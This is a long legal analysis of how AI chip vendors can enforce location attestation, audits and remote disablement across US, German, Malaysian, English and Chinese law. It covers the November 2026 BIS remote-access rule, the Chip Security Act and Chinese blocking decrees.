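A vendor that refuses these terms makes its chips harder to finance. It may also lose money if its customers fail. According to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, Nvidia has become something like a central bank for neoclouds.

A lender can't contract out of the risk of government action. In the milk case, another creditor had a claim on the farmer's quota, and the court held that his choice of collateral did not weaken the regulator's powers.

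### If the vendor fails

The vendor's insolvency can also harm the owner of a working chip. If the vendor closed its attestation service, customers could no longer obtain a pass. Chips that only report would keep computing, and their owners would have a good excuse for missing reports because nobody would be there to receive them. Chips that need regular permission to run would stop, much as Revolv's household hubs did when Nest shut down their service.

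In Chapter 11, the vendor's managers would probably keep the servers running at first, because the business would be worth little without them. Later, the managers could reject the contracts or sell the company to a buyer that doesn't want to run the service. An owner whose chips then stopped working would have a claim for damages and would share whatever money was available with the other creditors.

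Section 365(n) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, added in 1988, lets a licensee keep its rights to intellectual property if a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract. A chip's owner could therefore continue using licensed firmware. But the section doesn't require the bankrupt vendor to operate a server, issue new permissions or fix security flaws. It also offers less certainty for chips used in Germany, because its definition of intellectual property refers to American patents and copyrights.

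The owner might ask for a licence to run its own attestation server if the vendor fails, but section 365(n) may not protect a licence that has not yet come into effect. In a case Mondaq describes, a court held that the section did not protect Logitech, which was to receive a licence if a company failed to repay a note in full by a set date. A safer contract grants the licence immediately but lets the owner use it only if the vendor's service stops.

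Germany has no equivalent of section 365(n). When the German memory-chip maker Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, its administrator used section 103 to stop honouring its patent licences, including those held by Samsung and other chipmakers. In 2013 an American appeals court upheld protection for the licensees, but only for Qimonda's American patents.

A licence is also useless without the vendor's secret signing key if the chips accept only commands signed with it. That key is an asset of the vendor's estate. A purchaser could use it to demand fees from owners or, if hostile, to disable every chip that accepts commands signed with it. Depositing the key with an escrow agent, as software companies do with source code, protects owners if the key is lost but creates another place from which someone could steal it.

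A safer option would be for the vendor to sign an update before delivery that removes the need for its permission, and deposit it with an escrow agent. The agent would release the update if the service stopped for, say, 30 days and no successor took over. Smugglers would get the update too, so releasing it to protect owners would also end the vendor's control over every chip that could install it.

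## Conditions imposed by export-control law

American export law may bind the Malaysian company even though it never dealt with the vendor. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, apply to the chip wherever it goes. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, which include a change of user or of use. The German buyer re-exported 2,000 chips when it sent them to Malaysia. The Malaysian company would make an in-country transfer if it sold them to another buyer in Malaysia.

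The regulations also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can still be covered. They prohibit anyone from buying, using, storing, financing or servicing a controlled item if they know that someone has moved it, or is about to, in breach of the rules. Courts have mostly refused to let private sellers attach restrictions of this kind to goods.

### The rule of November 2026

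Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

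An interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrowed it from 19 November 2026. "Interim final" means that the rule already applies while the agency accepts comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. New section 744.24 requires a licence when all of these are true:

- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world.
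- The chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to certain customers.
- Those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
- The person making the transfer has "knowledge" of this.

Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate failure to find out. A vendor therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will rent the chips. BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, because a Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Beijing.

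BIS will decide licence applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it processes:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

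MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each one counts as two operations. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already count both, so it is enough to multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, leaving aside a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the advertised figure:

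TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The result is consistent with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equated an earlier quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 of them reach the threshold. TPP measures speed rather than total work, so the figure itself does not reflect how long a customer rents the chips.

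An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings that run as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that companies comment on how the rule adds up capacity.

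### Later owners and existing customers

Suppose a data centre in Germany buys chips to serve European companies and a year later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Under the rule, that change of use requires a licence even though the chips have not moved. The data centre's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original sale.

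Foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content are often exempt from the US Export Administration Regulations, but a company that knows of a prohibited use cannot gain that exemption by building the chips into other equipment.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the rule (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

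A separate part of the rule covers countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced AI chips to these countries, or transferring them within those countries, now requires a licence, regardless of the quantity or end customer. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

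### What lawyers dispute

The rule also makes assertions, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator accused over such a deployment would point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which BIS told the industry that cloud computing was outside the EAR. BIS could answer that the opinions dealt with the service and never permitted anyone to supply chips for a use that other rules prohibited.

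The extent of the agency's authority is also uncertain. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that many people perceive a gap in BIS's powers over the cloud. That perception helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House of Representatives. The bill would give BIS express power over remote access. Opponents of the rule can argue that Congress would not need the bill if the agency already had that power.

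BIS can reasonably reply that the rule regulates the supply of chips for a particular use, and that export law has long controlled the uses of goods. This argument is strongest for new chips being shipped to a data centre. It is weaker when the chips stay in their racks and only the customer renting them changes, because BIS must then treat a new rental agreement as a transfer of the hardware.

A court may not resolve this soon, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that companies use to challenge federal regulations. The question may first reach a court when BIS tries to penalise someone.

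### Licence conditions

BIS can attach conditions to the licences it issues. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing about conditions that apply to them, and some licences also require the exporter to obtain their written acknowledgement. A recipient that breaks such a condition violates the EAR as well as any contract that includes the condition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is a recent example. In January 2026, the agency stopped generally refusing licences to export certain chips to China and began considering applications case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The law firm Pillsbury lists several requirements:

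- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips.
- The application must address the recipient's physical security and how it screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The last requirement comes closest to a vendor's contract terms. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that exporters must make the final recipients vet their customers and users. A vendor that can't get a recipient to promise this can't expect a licence, so a buyer has little reason to negotiate over it. BIS could use the same method to require monthly attestation or audits for chips going to Malaysia.

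### Government inspections

BIS carries out its own audits, called end-use checks. American officials may visit a company before BIS grants a licence, to find out whether it is a plausible buyer, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. Export control officers at US embassies do much of this work.

These officers cannot enter a foreign building without the company's cooperation, and they usually need the host government's too. In China, the commerce ministry controls when visits take place. Under a policy from October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which usually cuts it off from controlled American goods.

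A company that wants more chips will therefore try to have the inspection carried out. But 60 days is six times the notice in the vendor's audit clause, and a smuggler could remove a great deal of equipment before then. The vendor's private right to audit is still useful alongside the government's checks, especially if the contract lets the vendor share the results with BIS.

### The Chip Security Act

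No American law yet requires AI chips to report their location. Nvidia set its tracking requirement itself, as a condition of sale. The Chip Security Act would make location reporting a legal duty, and evidence of smuggling has strengthened the case for it. In *No Red Flags*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

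The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as existing techniques make this practicable.

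The definition is broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical security. The listed options include location checks based on communication delay and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. One option is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses which. A chip without a cryptographic key could therefore comply through inspections. This matters for older chips already abroad, because the duty would apply to them the next time someone re-exported or transferred them.

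Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits could be predictable. This is a problem because, as described earlier, smugglers have moved chips after an inspection or installed replica servers. But the department would write the detailed rules, and it could still require random visits at short notice under that wording. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. A year is the maximum, though the version introduced in May 2025 allowed only about six months.

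Nvidia's objection to backdoors applies mainly to mechanisms that accept commands, since location checks and inspections don't let outsiders control the hardware. A capable smuggler can fool a location check, but the requirement to use what is practicable allows for some failures, and the department could reduce their number by adding inspections.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip-export bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to the Swedish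 news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and still needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days.

### Whether the law can require a shutdown

The committee's March version would require vendors to detect diversion, which they could do without being able to disable a chip. The 2025 version went slightly further by calling for a study of additional mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. This suggests that some legislators were considering a way to disable chips, although a study would not oblige vendors to build one. The negotiators may have changed the wording since March, so a vendor should rely only on the text that Congress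 enacts.

The November rule works through licences and does not require an off switch either. But BIS can make it illegal to keep using a chip. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS stressed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, even if the recipient is in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023, so some data centres may have received chips supplied without the required licence.

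BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). This wording implies that BIS could later tell them to stop. Operators would then have to switch off their own machines or risk a penalty, which is different from an order requiring the vendor to disable them remotely.

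The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might let the president order a remote shutdown, though this use would be legally untested. In a declared emergency, the Act allows the government to "direct and compel" dealings with foreign-owned property under American jurisdiction. A vendor in California is under American jurisdiction, but chips in Malaysia may not be.

These measures solve different problems for the vendor:

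| Measure | Where it exists | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor must obtain a promise | Licence conditions | Most of the buyer's power to refuse, and doubts about whether the vendor has a good reason for the clause | The promise is still a contract, so privity, review of standard terms and insolvency still limit the vendor's own claims |
| The holder must obey a rule | The EAR, including section 744.24 | The need for a contract with each owner, so privity and patent exhaustion no longer matter | The government has to find and punish the holder, perhaps abroad |
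| The state can order the vendor to disable chips | No express power in the November rule or the March bill | In the United States, probably the lack of the owner's consent under computer-misuse law, and the automatic stay | Foreign law, and possible claims for compensation |

Only the government can enforce the holder's duty. The vendor can't sue the Malaysian company for breaking export rules, but it can report what it knows to BIS.

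Export-control duties also strengthen some of the vendor's private remedies. Competition law limits a dominant company's freedom to withdraw support, and insolvency law may stop a vendor from ending a contract. But American law prohibits a vendor from servicing a chip that it knows was exported illegally, so an American court, at least, would regard refusing support as compliance with the law.

### Penalties for later holders

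The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 for each violation, according to Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. At the original price, the 2,000 resold chips were worth $60 million, so the maximum for an unlicensed resale would be:

2 × $60 million = $120 million

That is ten times the $12 million the German buyer would owe under the $1,000 charge for six months of missing reports. BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving intent, but it must prove knowledge where the rule requires it. Wilful violations are crimes, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

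A company with no American assets may ignore a fine, but BIS can also deny it export privileges, which prohibits others from supplying it with goods subject to the EAR. A cloud company that needs new chips every few years could hardly survive such an order, but a smuggler can form another company.

### The 2,000 chips in Malaysia

The date of the German buyer's resale matters. The table applies to chips that match the H100 and parties that have no American parent.

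| Transaction | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Sale from Germany to Malaysia before 19 November 2026 | Only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country |
| The same sale now | Yes |
| Resale within Malaysia now | Yes |
| Rental of 500 chips to a Chinese company | Not under section 744.24, if this is its only such customer |
| Rental of 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | Yes |
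| Shipment to China | Yes |

The first row leaves aside a worldwide licence requirement from January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed.

Together, the 2,000 chips have a TPP of about 31.6 million, or 2.6 times the threshold, so the Malaysian company would need a licence to rent most of them to Chinese customers. If it sells them, each further transfer within Malaysia also needs a licence. An extra sale through a shell company could defeat the vendor's private claims, but it is another violation under export-control law.

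The missing reports are not in themselves a violation, because the rule does not require monthly attestation and the Chip Security Act is not yet in force. A licence for the resale might have required reports, but the German buyer may not have applied for one. BIS would need evidence that the chips had moved or that their use had changed, such as shipping records, a failed inspection or the location data from the last reports.

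A data-centre owner that bought the chips from a trader would not break the rule against using illegally exported goods as long as it did not know about the export violation. Once it learned of the violation, continuing to use the chips could itself become a violation. If the vendor can identify the data centre, it can therefore send the owner a warning letter with the evidence, and send the evidence to BIS as well. The owner then has to consider whether it may lawfully keep using the chips.

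## Enforcement across borders and conflicting national laws

Suppose the vendor sues the German buyer in California and wins $12 million for the missing reports and an order to resume reporting. The Californian court can seize the buyer's assets in California, but it can't enforce its judgment in Germany or Malaysia. If the buyer keeps its money and chips abroad, the vendor needs help from the courts there.

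Whether they will help depends on four separate questions:

| Question | Usual answer | Can the contract change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which law governs the contract? | The law the parties chose | Yes, within limits |
| Which law decides who owns the chips? | The law of the place where the chips were when they changed hands | Generally not |
| Which criminal and regulatory law applies? | The law of the place where the chips are, sometimes alongside other countries' laws | No |
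| Will local courts enforce a foreign decision? | It depends on local law and treaties | Partly, by providing for arbitration |

### What a choice of Californian law covers

EU courts use the Rome I Regulation to decide which law governs a contract. It generally lets the parties choose, and England kept the same rules after Brexit. But under article 9, a German court applies Germany's "overriding mandatory provisions" regardless of the contract's terms. These are rules a country considers crucial to its public interests, such as its export controls.

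A German court has less freedom to apply another country's overriding rules. It may apply them if they make performance illegal in the country where the contract must be performed. A German court could therefore excuse a vendor from providing support from California if American law forbids it. The vendor would find it harder to use American law against a buyer that must perform its duties in Germany.

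The court can still treat foreign law as a fact. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), Greece had cut the pay of a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg under its austerity laws. The EU's Court of Justice held that German courts could not apply those laws directly but could take them into account where German law allowed it. A German judge deciding whether a vendor behaved reasonably might similarly consider the penalties it faced in America.

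Choosing Californian law in a contract does not usually affect who owns the goods. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), thieves took Japanese artworks from England to Italy and sold them there. When the buyer sent them to London for auction, the English High Court held that Italian law decided whether he had become the owner. China unusually lets parties choose the law that governs ownership of movable goods, though their choice probably could not harm an outsider.

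The contract can't displace local criminal law either, including the computer offences described earlier. If a vendor disables chips in Germany and their owner sues for interference with its property, a German court will normally apply German law because the damage happened there.

### Taking a judgment abroad

No treaty obliges Germany, the United Kingdom, Malaysia or China to enforce US civil judgments, so each country applies its own rules.

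Germany recognises a foreign judgment if, among other things, the foreign court had jurisdiction by German standards, the defendant had proper notice and the result does not violate basic principles of German law. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice considered a Californian judgment of about $750,000. It allowed enforcement of the compensation but not of $400,000 in punitive damages. A German court would be more likely to enforce the vendor's $12 million, since German law allows contract penalties. But the buyer is insolvent, so the judgment would only help the vendor prove a claim that might pay $600,000.

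English and Malaysian courts generally enforce American judgments only if they are for a fixed sum of money, so they would not enforce the order to resume reports. The defendant must also have been present in California, taken part in the case or agreed to the court's jurisdiction. The Malaysian company did none of these things, so a default judgment against it probably could not be enforced in Malaysia. Malaysia has a simpler registration procedure for judgments from certain places, including the United Kingdom but not the United States. A vendor that expects its customers to have assets in Malaysia might therefore prefer an English court to a Californian one.

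Chinese courts can recognise American judgments on the basis of reciprocity. In 2017, a Wuhan court recognised a Los Angeles judgment after American courts had enforced a Chinese one. That case was an ordinary commercial dispute, but a judgment enforcing US chip controls would be far more sensitive.

Recognition of foreign judgments can also hurt the vendor. California enforces many foreign money judgments, so if a German court awarded the lender damages for disabled chips, the lender could try to collect from the vendor at home.

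### Arbitration

An arbitration clause sends disputes to private arbitrators. Their decision, called an award, is usually easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Malaysia and China.

Under the convention, a local court must enforce an award unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For example, it may refuse if the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate, if one side could not present its case, or if the arbitrators decided something outside their authority. It may also refuse if enforcement would violate local public policy.

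Courts usually interpret public policy narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA* (1974), an American contractor had abandoned a paper mill in Egypt after Egypt broke off relations with the United States in 1967. It argued that enforcing an award against it would contradict American foreign policy. A federal appeals court enforced the award anyway, because a foreign-policy disagreement did not offend "basic notions of morality and justice".

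In *Soleimany v Soleimany* (1998), a father and son had illegally exported carpets from Iran, and arbitrators awarded the son a share of the profits. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the award. A smuggler who won an arbitration over its share of diverted chips might have the same problem in England.

In China, a lower court that wants to refuse a foreign arbitral award must refer the question to a higher court, and ultimately to the Supreme People's Court. This protects foreign companies from local favouritism, but it would not help if the national government opposed the award. A Chinese court would have obvious public-policy grounds for refusing to enforce an award that made a data centre accept a remote shutdown for the sake of US export controls. It would be more likely to enforce an award of damages for breach of contract.

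Arbitrators can order a buyer to send reports or admit an auditor, but they need a court to punish disobedience. They also have no authority over the Malaysian company, which never agreed to arbitrate. A pass-on clause should therefore include the arbitration agreement.

### Subsidiaries and foreign export rules

If a vendor ignores a foreign court, its opponent may turn to the vendor's local subsidiary. A subsidiary is a separate company, so it does not automatically owe what its parent owes. But the opponent can sue the subsidiary directly if it signed the contract or took part in the shutdown. A court may also be able to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary. Ordering the subsidiary to restart the chips is less useful if only the parent in California has the signing key.

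In *Fruehauf v. Massardy* (1965), a French court took control of a subsidiary away from its American parent. Fruehauf's French subsidiary had agreed to supply trailers for trucks bound for China, and the US Treasury told the parent to stop the deal. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator, who could carry out the contract.

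A Dutch court reached a similar result in 1982, when the United States extended its export controls to foreign subsidiaries to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline. The court ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver its equipment. The British government went further and used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid several companies from complying with the American controls.

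Courts have been more willing to give effect to a foreign rule when they sympathised with it. In 1960 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a contract to obtain American borax by deceiving US export officials was void. The court reasoned that the embargo on the Soviet bloc protected West Germany too. In *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1957), the House of Lords refused to enforce a contract to get jute bags to South Africa in breach of an Indian export ban.

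A German court would probably follow the borax case if chips had been smuggled to a foreign army. It would be less likely to do so if a German data centre had rented chips to a Chinese company for civilian work, in a deal that was legal under German law and prohibited only by the American rule of November 2026.

Section 7 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance prohibits German companies from declaring that they will join a boycott of another country, with exceptions for sanctions that the UN, the EU or Germany has also adopted. A company that promises to refuse all Chinese customers because American law requires it could breach this rule, so promising only to report serial numbers is much safer.

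### China and the H20

The conflict is sharpest in China. On 31 July 2025, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China to satisfy US export limits. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied having backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" its chips.

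The regulator's statement relied on a political proposal and unnamed experts. Neither shows that the H20 contained a shutdown function, and the regulator cited no test of the chip. But the regulator could damage Nvidia's business without proving anything in court. Chinese officials later stopped local technology companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to a CNBC article republished by Vietnam Star.

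Officials had also warned Nvidia against tracking features, so their objections extend to attestation. Nvidia's monitoring software raises this concern even though Nvidia says it is read-only, because it estimates where chips are.

TRT World (2025) reported that the regulator cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. The Data Security Law prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese data centre could therefore break the law by providing a location report for an American export audit, even if its contract required the report. The Cybersecurity Law bars suppliers of network products from installing malicious programs, and the government can review purchases for critical infrastructure. After such a review in 2023, the government told infrastructure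 operators to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron.

### China's blocking laws

A blocking law forbids people to obey certain foreign laws. China has built up several since 2020.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits carrying out or assisting a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations, and victims can sue for compensation. The commerce ministry's blocking rules, also from 2021, mainly concern foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The ministry issued an order under these rules on 2 May 2026, after the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* says the order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising, enforcing or complying with those sanctions.

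In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added Decree 835, which works in stages. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, officials first assess whether a foreign measure violates international law, lacks an appropriate connection to the foreign country, or harms Chinese interests. If they identify it as improper, nobody may carry it out or assist with it. Officials can then:

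- order a particular company not to comply;
- put foreign companies that promote or help implement the measure on a "Malicious Entity List", and freeze their assets in China or ban trade with them;
- extend those sanctions to companies that a listed company controls.

Chinese citizens and organisations harmed by someone's compliance can also sue for compensation. The decree allows exemptions only for a "Chinese citizen or organization", so a vendor's Chinese subsidiary could presumably apply, but its Californian parent may not be eligible.

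The American rule on remote access is an obvious target for these laws because it restricts Chinese companies' dealings with data centres in countries such as Malaysia. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" the day after the Commerce Department issued it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither statement formally identified the rule as improper under Decree 835.

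By the end of November 2026, China had used the decree twice, both times to stop people from assisting EU subsidy investigations. One investigation was into the security company Nuctech and the other into the online retailer JD.com. This count comes from a US government advisory covered in China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). The decree is therefore untested against chip vendors.

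A vendor could argue that its contract is a private arrangement and that it isn't carrying out a foreign state's measure, but the contract's wording may undermine that argument. The attestation clause is more likely to survive in Germany if it limits the use of data to export compliance, but in China the same words would link the clause to American law. Public announcements can also create that link. Martin reported that Nvidia plans to implement the American remote-access rule for its servers worldwide.

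Decree 834, on supply-chain security, is a further obstacle to audits. The US advisory warned that China could use it to punish due diligence and audits (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). This is a rival government's reading of the law, and China's commerce ministry rejected it the next day (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026). Still, a vendor would be unwise to send an auditor into a Chinese data centre without local legal advice.

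### The EU's narrower statute

The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain American laws, bars courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies recover losses the laws cause them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if it would otherwise suffer serious harm.

The statute applies only to the American measures on Cuba and Iran listed in its annex. The chip controls aren't among them, so the German buyer can send its reports without breaching the statute. China's decree has no fixed list, and officials can apply its broad criteria to almost any foreign measure.

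*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows what would change if the EU added the chip controls to its blocking statute. Telekom had ended an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts after the United States reimposed sanctions. The Court of Justice held that the statute's ban on complying with listed foreign laws applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to act. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was obeying the sanctions, Telekom had to prove that it ended the contracts for another reason. But national courts also had to consider whether undoing the termination would cause Telekom disproportionate losses.

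### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A supplier can also get caught between a foreign government's sanctions and a customer's lawsuit in a country without a blocking law. On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft, a US company, then suspended its services to Nayara, including email. According to S&P Global, Nayara said the suspension restricted access to its own data and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

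Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court and asked for an interim injunction. WorldECR (2025) reported that Nayara used India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets courts grant temporary protection in disputes headed for arbitration. On 28 July the court issued notice, requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing on 30 July, and Nayara withdrew its case.

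Nayara later overstated the outcome by saying that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. LawChakra's *Nayara Energy Withdraws Case Against Microsoft After Sudden Suspension Sparks Legal Showdown* reported that the court made no interim order. *Nayara drops lawsuit as Microsoft restores access* (Yadav, 2025) reported that the court saw no reason to keep the case open once the services were back, and left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. The court did not decide whether European sanctions could excuse a breach of an Indian contract.

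The timing suggests that the lawsuit put pressure on Microsoft. The owner of disabled chips could also sue, and could argue, as Nayara could not, that the vendor had interfered with the owner's own hardware. A vendor with a local subsidiary should expect to be in court within days of a shutdown.

### The three conditions in five places

Malaysia is more cooperative than China. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. So if the vendor learns that the 2,000 chips are about to leave Malaysia, it can alert Malaysian officials.

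The table applies where the first buyer still has the chips, is solvent, has paid in full and has agreed to the narrower clauses set out earlier. The vendor's position against the Malaysian company is weaker.

| Where the chips are | Monthly attestation | Audit | Remote disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Enforceable, most easily through an agreed charge | Enforceable, by court order if money is inadequate | Perhaps, with clear consent. Untested for fully paid AI chips. |
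| England | Enforceable, most easily through an agreed charge | Enforceable, but a court may prefer damages to an order | Only with very clear consent. Untested for AI chips. |
| Germany | Enforceable if limited to export compliance | Enforceable, with higher maximum fines than for attestation | Probably only with a court order. Untested between businesses. |
| Malaysia | Probably enforceable, and an arbitral award is easier to use than a Californian judgment | Probably enforceable in the same way | Risky without the owner's clear consent or a local order. Untested. |
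| China | Doubtful if the reports are for American officials. Untested. | Doubtful because of Decree 834 and data law. Untested. | Very unlikely if it serves US export controls. Untested. |

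## When disabling chips by state order requires compensation

Suppose the US government orders the vendor to disable the 8,000 chips in Germany, and the vendor complies. The owner could still sue the vendor in a German court, and it might also want the US government to pay for the chips.

A state expropriates private property when it takes it or does something to it that has much the same effect. Most constitutions and many treaties allow this for a public purpose but require the state to pay compensation. Only a state can expropriate property, so a vendor that disables chips on its own initiative commits at most a breach of contract, a tort or a crime, and the owner can claim only from the vendor.

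### When the vendor acts for the state

A written order is an act of the state, so responsibility is fairly clear. It is less clear when officials pressure the vendor informally.

The American test comes from *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014). General Motors and Chrysler had ended hundreds of dealers' franchises during their 2009 bankruptcies. The dealers sued the government, saying it had made the terminations a condition of rescuing the manufacturers. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most compensation claims against the US government, held that the government could be liable only if it directly intended the harm. It also had to have coerced the manufacturers, not merely persuaded them, unless they were acting as its agents. Chrysler's dealers later lost at trial, partly because the court found no coercion.

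An official who tells a vendor about missing reports has not coerced it into disabling chips. Threatening to refuse all the vendor's future export licences comes closer to coercion. The vendor could still refuse, but Chrysler could also have refused the government's terms, even though it risked liquidation without the rescue money.

In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission set out international law's own tests for when a company's act counts as the state's. It does if the company follows the state's instructions or acts under its direction or control, if the law gives the company governmental powers, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. A vendor that disables chips because it hopes to please the Commerce Department meets none of these tests.

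### Seizing goods and regulating their use

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The rule is strictest for seizures. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year, under a scheme to stabilise the market. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them the raisins' market value, about $480,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was a taking, because the Constitution protects goods from seizure as fully as it protects land. But it also repeated an earlier warning that new regulation may make goods "economically worthless" without creating a right to compensation.

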